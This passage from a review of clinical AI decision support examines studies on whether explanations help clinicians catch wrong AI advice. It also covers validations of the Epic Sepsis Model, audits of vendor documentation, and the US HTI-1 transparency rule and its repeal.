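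Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it didn't. The advantage of reasoning remained in a regression that adjusted for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and the difference was not significant. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), so they may not have used it to judge the answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists did worst with lists, following a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time.

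The reader's knowledge also matters. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Some saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a language model's written explanation. The model was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each person's unaided answers.

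| | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. This is the pattern expected from explanations that persuade clinicians without helping them notice errors. On these figures, the explanation improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. The language model received the prediction before it wrote the explanation, so when the prediction was wrong, it wrote text supporting the wrong prediction. In one case, the explanation for a harmless but irregular mole matched its irregularities to the signs of melanoma.

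Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. Physicians who saw the written explanation were better at judging when they were right.

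The physicians resisted wrong advice much better than the lay participants. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports the lead author's explanation that clinicians have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. Another reason may be that people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose to bad advice.

Xu and colleagues found that both groups did worse on wrong predictions when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. That order is hard to avoid with ward alerts, which are meant to reach nurses who may not yet suspect a problem. A hospital could still ask the nurse to assess the patient before opening the list of reasons.

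### Advice based on hospital records

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which intensive care physicians improved on poor advice without being given an explanation. The model used structured hospital data, such as vital signs, medications and other illnesses, to find similar past patients. It compared their death rates under different treatments and recommended the combination of fluids and blood pressure drugs with the lowest rate. On 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but not in several groups of complex cases.

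The researchers then chose six complex cases, asked five sepsis experts to rate every available treatment, and randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to receive one of three kinds of advice. Each physician also decided one case unaided.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
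| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

When the advice was poor, physicians who saw one recommendation often chose a similar plan instead, for instance by accepting the fluids but changing the drugs. Several wrote that the advice had made them think harder. This suggests that clinicians can use what they know about the patient to correct bad advice. But they chose the exact plan recommended 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, with no significant difference between good and poor advice. The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant.

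The results also count against Durán and Jongsma's suggestion that software should rank several treatments. Physicians who saw options to consider did no better than unaided physicians, and some found conflicting options frustrating. Sivaraman and colleagues did not test feature attributions, so their results don't show whether a list of reasons would have helped.

Studies that test such lists on hospital data have mostly measured other things. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports on 63 surgeons and physicians who decided on blood products before surgery. They saw the tool's result alone, the result with Shapley values, or the result with Shapley values and a clinical explanation. They were most likely to accept the advice when it came with the clinical explanation. Average usability ratings for the three versions were 60, 69 and 73 out of 100. *Interpretability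 of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) describes a test of whether 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians could understand Shapley values and what they thought of them. These results can help a developer design a screen, but they don't show how many errors clinicians would catch.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses about a tool very like the invented one, which gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. In two scenarios, the clinicians saw a correct alert with two conflicting lists of reasons, produced by different methods. Most weren't troubled by this, provided the alert was accurate. They valued explanations for complex patients and junior staff, and expected to need them less as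 they got to know the tool. Clinicians who can accept either of two conflicting lists are probably using them more for reassurance than to check the alert.

### What reasons add to a bare prediction

In several studies, most of the improvement in clinicians' performance came from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3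 with an explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation was again not significant, and some sonographers did worse with it than without it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. It also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Neither analysis was limited to clinicians.

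Reviews of clinical studies are a little more favourable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as the first view predicts. But it also found cases of the opposite, and clinicians often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. That measure can improve just because clinicians accept more advice, as in the invented example above.

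Some positive results come from studies that could not have found harm from wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice.

Explanations may work better when clinicians can check each part. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let users verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but did not help them evaluate how the system reached its overall classification. Similarly, a nurse on a ward can recheck a breathing rate in a list of vital signs, but can't tell from the list that the model has given age too much weight.

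### Showing confidence instead of reasons

Some researchers warn clinicians about a prediction's reliability instead of explaining the prediction. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows why such a warning is needed. In this randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

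Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That average includes three patients for whom the advice was sound. If scores for those patients were not reduced, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so most of these physicians saw the errors by choice.

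*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of cues meant to keep physicians from relying too much on AI advice. The 72 physicians, who were trained in AI, assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating of each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

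Jabbour and colleagues also randomised clinicians and showed them wrong advice, but their heat maps brought no significant gain on the biased model's predictions. The gain from the cues was significant, but it is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much they helped with the three wrong recommendations. The cues were also tested together, so either one may have produced the gain. Finally, researchers inserted the errors. Other language models may easily notice an inserted mistake, but they could share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and a wrong recommendation with a green light might be worse than one with no light.

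For the invented tool, an equivalent message would be "lactate is 23 hours old" or "few similar patients in the training data". Nobody has shown that nurses would use such a message well. Clinicians' own confidence is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision tool were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, and their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy.

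Disagreement between parts of a tool may also warn clinicians of a wrong prediction. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 lay people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they were shown that the sources agreed, but showing them a conflict made no difference. Pricing cars is very different from clinical work, but a hospital whose tool combines separate models for notes and vital signs should not assume that staff will react to a conflict on the screen unless a rule requires them to.

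### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

A vendor can truthfully advertise that explanations "improve" a tool on the basis of quite different measurements.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ratings in a questionnaire or interview | Whether the tool deserves the trust |
| Agreement | How often clinicians follow the advice | Whether the advice was right |
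| Accuracy | How often decisions match a known answer | Whether clinicians caught errors or just followed a good model |
| Time | Seconds or minutes to a decision | Whether the decision was better |
| Patient outcome | Deaths, intensive care transfers, complications | Which part of the tool or response made the difference |

Most of the literature is about whether clinicians trust AI tools and agree with them. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviews 22 studies, 17 of them qualitative, to identify what makes health professionals accept AI. Higher agreement is an improvement only if it is concentrated in the cases where the tool was right. The blood product study found higher acceptance, but we can't tell from it which cases accounted for the increase.

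Researchers seldom treat decision time as an outcome. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step text averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts and answers, the advantage of step-by-step text over no AI fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from spending longer on each case, which a night nurse can't always do.

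None of these experiments measured patient outcomes. The Stanford and Korean evaluations did, but they compared patients or periods with and without the alerts and did not test whether including reasons in the alerts affected outcomes.

### What a vignette can't show

A vignette (a written case, sometimes with images) gives the clinician all the available information at once. The nurse on the invented ward can get more by going to the bedside, and a list of reasons is mainly useful for showing what to check there. A vignette participant who suspects that a breathing rate is wrong can't recount it, so vignettes may underestimate how much explanations can help.

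Other differences probably have the opposite effect. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and no other patients. The nurse has a whole bay to look after and answers 70 false alarms for every 30 true ones. After a month of this, the nurse may stop reading the list. A study lasting 18 minutes, the median in the sepsis experiment, is too short to measure that.

Errors are also much more frequent in experiments than in practice. Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model for half of the AI cases, and half of the recommendations in the ChatGPT trials contained errors. Participants who see a wrong answer every few minutes may become more suspicious than nurses who see a faulty input once a fortnight.

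"Wrong" also means something different on a ward. A mole either is or isn't a melanoma, but a 24% risk can be correct even if the patient stays well, as 76 of every 100 such patients should. The prediction is wrong if staff mistyped an input, if the lactate result is too old to be useful, or if the tool overstates risk for everyone. A list of reasons could expose the first two errors, but only a calibration check would expose the third.

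Most of the clinicians in these studies were doctors, but ward alerts usually go to nurses. An explanation attached to an alert also can't help the 20 patients in the invented group of 1,000 who deteriorated without an alert.

### A trial that could settle it

A randomised trial on working wards is still needed. Researchers would randomise whole wards rather than individual shifts, because nurses who learned from the reasons on one shift would carry that knowledge to the next. Some wards would see the score alone, some the score with its main reasons, and some the score with a warning about old or unusual data. All wards would use the same software, threshold and response procedure.

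The trial's two main outcomes would need to be how often staff identified a faulty alert and how often they responded promptly to a sound one. Explanations work as the first view claims only if they raise the first rate without lowering the second. Reviewers who didn't know which display a ward had used could identify faulty alerts from a complete log and later corrections to the chart. The researchers would also record the time to a bedside assessment, transfers to intensive care and deaths.

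Faulty alerts are rare, which makes such a trial large. Suppose staff identify 50% of them from the score alone and the researchers want to detect an increase to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 faulty alerts

If one alert in 20 is faulty, each group would need 7,700 alerts. The invented tool raises 100 alerts per 1,000 patients, so two groups would need about 154,000 patients and three groups about 231,000. The true number would be higher because nurses on the same ward tend to respond alike.

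Researchers can't plant errors in real patients' alerts to speed up a study, but they can plant them in simulated patients' alerts during ordinary shifts. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a useful additional test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for an insulin dose recommendation in ten cases without telling the clinicians who reviewed them. A nurse who responds the same way to real and shuffled reasons isn't using them. A hospital could run that test in a few weeks, before joining a trial that would need several hospital groups.

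## Do documents and local checks reveal a failing tool?

Even a perfect list of reasons explains only one alert at a time. The hospital's committee is responsible for finding faults that affect every patient, and supporters of the other three views disagree about how it should find them. Supporters of the second view want it to read the tool's documents, supporters of the third want it to test the tool's numbers on local patients, and supporters of the fourth want it to log every run. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful test case because it came with a document, hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and researchers later checked it against patient outcomes.

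### A sepsis model that looked sound on paper

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites.

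*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. An external validation is a test on patients from outside the developer's data. The Michigan patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63.

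At a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 67%. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 843, 660 had received timely antibiotics, so clinicians had probably already suspected an infection. The other 183 had not, so the model flagged one patient whose treatment was late for every 38 patients it flagged.

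Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how Epic defined sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

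The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis. A later study, covered in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. An alert that arrives after a doctor has acted can still raise the model's AUROC, but it is of little use on the ward.

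The model's weak performance was not limited to Michigan. The meta-analysis pooled three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results differed greatly between hospitals, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A single performance figure in a vendor's document therefore could not have been accurate for every hospital.

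### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team checking many patients, and had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before switching the model on. Epic also said in its statement, which Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into it.

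The point about the threshold is only partly right. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least 67% of cases, and probably more. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC. The point about tuning is stronger, since a hospital that fitted the model to its own patients might have done better. But if the model needs tuning, hospitals can't rely on the vendor's figures without local work.

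ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study that favored Epic's model. Patients whose physicians received the alerts got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital. This doesn't contradict the Michigan result. A model that ranks patients poorly can still help if staff respond quickly to correct alerts, and a hospital that measured only the AUROC would miss that benefit.

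Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic's documents now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. The second version, released in 2022, replaced a model that a committee could in principle have read with gradient-boosted trees, which nobody can follow by eye.

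### What later tests found

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four US health systems. The second version, which each system had tuned on its own past patients, triggered the alerts while the first ran unseen in the background. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston, before staff could see its scores.

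| Test | Version | Hospital stays or visits | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | First | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7% to 14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second, tuned | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13% to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not tuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

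The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 study defined sepsis differently and the later studies included emergency department visits. The fairest comparison is within the four systems, where the second version did better at every site. Local tuning may explain some of that gain, but the AUROC of 0.86 without tuning suggests that it can't explain all of it.

The researchers also checked whether the second version still copied clinicians' suspicions. They moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so that only scores from before anyone had acted counted. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

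These results favour the third view, since the less readable model gave the better numbers. But a committee would need details that an AUROC leaves out, including the threshold each hospital needs. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Epic suggested 25 for initial evaluations, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more at Emory.

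The second version also gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUROC of 0.82 there excludes them.

How researchers count matters even more. Tuttle and colleagues analysed the same patients in two ways. They first used one score per hospital stay, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This produced the AUROC of 0.86. They also assessed each hour of a stay separately, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was then 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

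Nurses see the model's alerts one at a time, as in the second method. The first method discards false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so the model has less time to be wrong about them. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found better AUROCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The two studies' results may differ because their sites had tuned the model or because they did not average hour by hour.

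Both studies looked at silencing, in which the software sends no further alerts for eight hours after the first. At the four health systems, silencing cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. At the Boston hospitals, it lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alarms, and each one silenced alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The problem came from the alert settings, which each hospital chooses, so a vendor's document would not have revealed it.

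### Which record would have shown the fault first

The first version raised too many false alarms and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Four kinds of record could have given some sign of these faults.

| Record | Earliest sign of trouble | When | What it would not have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of reasons | "Antibiotics ordered" among the reasons for a sepsis alert | The first such alert | How often this happened; any missed patient |
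| Vendor's document | A definition of sepsis based on billing codes and clinicians' actions | Before purchase | How much this mattered locally |
| Event log | Alerts for 18% of patients | Within days | Whether the alerts were right |
| Local validation | AUROC of 0.63 and 67% of cases missed | After a few weeks of patients | Why the model failed |

The tool's list of reasons could have revealed the problem first, but only if a nurse had asked why a sepsis warning depended on someone having already treated the sepsis. The document gave a similar clue to readers who already knew that billing codes are a poor guide to sepsis. The AUROC reported in the document would have reassured other readers.

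More than a year before the validation was published, Michigan's committee switched the model off because of false alerts. Bedside staff could see the false alerts, but finding the 1,709 missed cases required comparing stored scores with later diagnoses.

That comparison needs fewer patients than the published study used. The usual formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of *A*, measured on *m* patients with sepsis and *n* without, is

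SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). With an AUROC of 0.63, 100 patients with sepsis and 1,400 without, the standard error is about 0.03 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.69. This is enough to rule out Epic's lowest figure of 0.76. Michigan had about 120 hospital stays a day in the study period, so 1,500 stays took less than two weeks. A hospital with 10 a day would need five months.

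Deciding who had sepsis is harder. The 2021 and 2026 studies used different definitions, and the later one counted only patients who received both cultures and antibiotics. As in the Bern pilot, alerts that prompt doctors to order these tests or drugs could inflate the tool's measured accuracy. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the sepsis rate after the second version went live, which suggests this effect was small. A hospital can largely avoid the effect by running a new tool silently first, as the Boston hospitals did.

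Local validation also depends on a log of every score and its time, including the low scores that triggered no alert. Logs like this revealed faults in the MedLog pilots. But a log is of little use unless someone compares the scores with outcomes.

A committee could use the vendor's document to plan the test. If the document states that scores are unreliable before the first blood count, the committee knows to count those patients separately. If it lists antibiotic orders among the inputs, the committee knows to test the scores produced before the first order. The document can help in this way without revealing the fault itself, as long as it is complete.

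### How much the documents contain

Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, measured how complete such documents were. They combined 15 reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD, Model Cards and Model Facts, into a list of 220 distinct items. Four reviewers used the list to check the documents, called model briefs, for Epic's 12 most widely adopted models as of March 2021, including the sepsis model and the Deterioration Index.

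The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, with a narrow range of 31% to 47%. The briefs described a model's purpose well but did a poor job of showing whether its results would hold elsewhere.

| Item | Share of briefs that reported it |
|---|---|
| How staff should use the model | 100% |
| Definition of the predicted outcome | 100% |
| AUROC | 100% |
| How the developer handled missing data | 50% |
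| Version of the model | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 42% |
| How the vendor or hospital updates or tunes the model | 42% |
| Test on patients from outside the development data | 33% |
| Performance in subgroups of patients | 33% |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | 0% |
| Calibration plot | 0% |

The 39% median is harsh in that the 220 items include 28 performance measures, and no useful document would report them all. Excluding those measures raised the median only to 43%. But the reviewers gave credit when in doubt, which made the figure higher. For example, they counted a brief as describing how to test a model in a new setting even if it only told the hospital to contact a support representative.

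Epic's sepsis brief contained 71% of the applicable items from the Model Facts label and 47% of those from Model Cards. It defined the outcome, stated the model's purpose and gave an AUROC, yet the model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan. A weak model can therefore have documentation that scores well on a checklist. The most useful missing items were test results from other hospitals and a calibration plot, which require someone to validate the model first.

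After Lu and colleagues discussed a draft of the audit with Epic's data scientists, Epic responded by adding confidence intervals, its method for filling in missing data, and more detail about the algorithms to its documents. The audit covered one vendor at one time, so the 39% figure does not describe the industry. The audit also predates the 31 source attributes. An audit of those would have to check separately whether vendors filled in the fields and whether the entries were informative.

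Academic papers were no better on external validation, the item that mattered most here. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 164 published models, only 12% of which had an external validation.

### Whether anyone reads them

Completeness matters only if someone reads the document. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who build or introduce AI tools in health care. Each saw the same model, a network of linked probabilities, described in three ways: as a Model Card, as a Model Facts label and through the TRIPOD-AI checklist. The interviews produced four main findings:

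- Clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developer had left out, so that they could compare the patient in front of them.
- They found the AUROC hard to apply and preferred false positives and false negatives at the threshold where they would act.
- Both groups wanted specific warnings against misuse, and the AI experts said that developers often fill in these sections too vaguely.
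- Both groups wanted a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail for those who ask for it.

The participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the Model Card least, but thought no format was enough alone. Model Facts left out the exclusions and the size of the training data. The TRIPOD-AI checklist included both, but some participants found its language too technical.

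Several clinicians doubted their colleagues would read any of this information. They expected people to skip or forget disclaimers and to tire of pop-up warnings. One said of references, "people aren't going to look at them very much". The experts suggested that the software block predictions for patients outside the tool's scope, but some clinicians wanted to make that decision themselves.

The sixteen volunteers came from specialist centres and professional networks, so they are probably more interested in the subject than most hospital staff. Of the 26 clinicians invited, eight declined for lack of time and ten gave no reason, which hints that clinicians may pay little attention to such documents. Everyone also saw the three formats in the same order, which may have affected their preferences. The interviews show what clinicians say they would want to read, but not what they open during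 a shift.

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the US health IT office (ASTP/ONC) proposed dropping its source attribute requirement. It wrote that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened the source attributes. It also knew of no case in which the requirement had led a hospital to remove a poor tool or test one on local data. Vendors had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use them. When the office issued the requirement, it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now said that such benefits were not appearing.

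This is weak evidence that nobody reads the descriptions. The office gave no count of how often users opened them. For a different feature, which helps staff merge lists of medicines, the same proposal cites vendors' own test reports, including 66 million medications reconciled by Epic's customers. Nobody had published similar figures for source attributes. Hospitals had had source attributes for less than a year, which is too short for a study of their effects to be completed and published. The vendors who reported that clinicians had no time for the descriptions were also the companies that had to write them.

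It is still a warning to supporters of the second view, who had argued that openness would help hospitals choose better tools but after a year could not point to one published example. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tuned it or found that it worked for their patients. But published evidence of a fault, which is much clearer than a line in a vendor's description, had not been enough to get the model retired.

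### Are committees the real readers?

Supporters of the second view can reply that bedside use is the wrong measure. A committee needs to read a description once, before it buys a tool, and perhaps again after an update. Epic's second sepsis model was in use at 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations. If one careful person at each organisation had read its description, all the hospitals would have been covered, yet a count of clicks by ward staff would be close to zero. A committee might also read a copy sent by email, which the record system would not log.

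This is a reasonable reply to the office's argument, but it doesn't fit everything the office had promised. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" The office expected bedside staff to take an interest, so their apparent lack of interest counts against that part of the policy.

There is little evidence that committees use the descriptions. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a handbook on AI governance, requires source attributes when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. It also reports that several large academic medical centres have adopted model cards for their own tools. This shows that some hospitals collect the documents, but not that a document has ever led one to reject a tool.

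The sepsis model also suggests a limit to what a hospital can learn from documents. A committee that studied the 2018 figures carefully would have learned that the model did well at three other health systems. Its best response would have been to ask for a local test. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without one.

For the invented deterioration tool, the local test line is therefore a better check for failure than the rest of the card. In that test, the tool caught 30 of 50 deteriorations. If it had been as weak as the first sepsis model, it would have caught about 17, and a committee that had been promised 60% would have noticed. The committee can use the other lines to decide what to test next, such as calibration in patients over 85.

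### What would settle it

The easiest missing fact to collect is how often people open a tool's description. Record systems already log who opens a patient's chart, and vendors could similarly count openings of the description, separately for ward staff and committee members. A hospital could do this for its own tools without waiting for a rule. The counts would show whether anyone opens the documents, but not whether the documents change decisions.

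An experiment could test that. Researchers would give hospital committees a file on a tool with a known fault, such as the first sepsis model under another name, and a file on a sound tool. Some committees would see only the vendor's original document, some would see a complete version with all 31 items, and some would see the complete version plus results from 1,500 of the hospital's own patients. The main outcome would be how often committees rejected the faulty tool and accepted the sound one.

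Suppose 30% of committees would reject the faulty tool after reading the complete document and 60% would do so after seeing local results as well. By the calculation used for the trial of explanations, each group needs

7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 40 committees

A study of this size is feasible, but detecting the smaller difference between the vendor's short document and the complete one would require many more committees. The experiment would also overstate how much documents help, because people read more carefully when they know researchers are watching.

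A trial on working wards would be more convincing. Researchers would randomly assign hospitals about to adopt a tool to either their usual approval process or a silent run of a few weeks, with every score logged and compared with outcomes before any nurse saw an alert. They would then measure how long each hospital took to find a fault and what it did next. The second measure is essential because many organisations kept the first sepsis model after its faults were public.

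## What the law requires, and whether it should

Many hospitals kept the first Epic sepsis model after researchers published its faults, and no US law required them to test or replace it. Lawmakers in the US, the EU and England have each written different parts of the four views into their rules and imposed them on different people. The US put a documentation duty on vendors and will drop it on 28 December 2026. The EU has the widest set of duties, but most don't yet apply to hospital tools.

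### The US documentation duty

On 9 January 2024 ONC (2024) published HTI-1, the rule that created the 31 source attributes. Vendors had to comply from January 2025. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That includes logistic regression, boosted trees and language models. A points system that an expert panel agreed by discussion falls outside the definition because it wasn't trained on data.

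Vendors didn't have to include predictive tools in their record software, and certification is voluntary. But hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so a vendor that wants hospital customers has little choice but to get certified.

HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to disclose publicly how they did it, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. This duty came closest to the third view because it included monitoring for falling performance after launch. But it required a process rather than a result, so a vendor with a badly calibrated tool could comply by describing how it checked calibration.

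The source attributes had a similar weakness. A vendor could state that no information was available for several items, including external validation. A hospital would at least learn that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere, which is worth knowing before buying it.

HIMSS lists one more feature, which resembles part of an event log. Certified software had to let staff give feedback on an intervention and export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. But the regulation applied this requirement to decision support based on published guidelines, and the export left out the inputs and the version, so it could not have helped an investigator reconstruct the invented patient's 24%.

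### Why the office repealed it

The repeal is part of HTI-5, a wider rule that removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 October 2026 as the publication date and 28 December as the date most of the rule takes effect. The documentation duty will have lasted just under two years. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule removes the requirement to display source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, and the risk management requirement.

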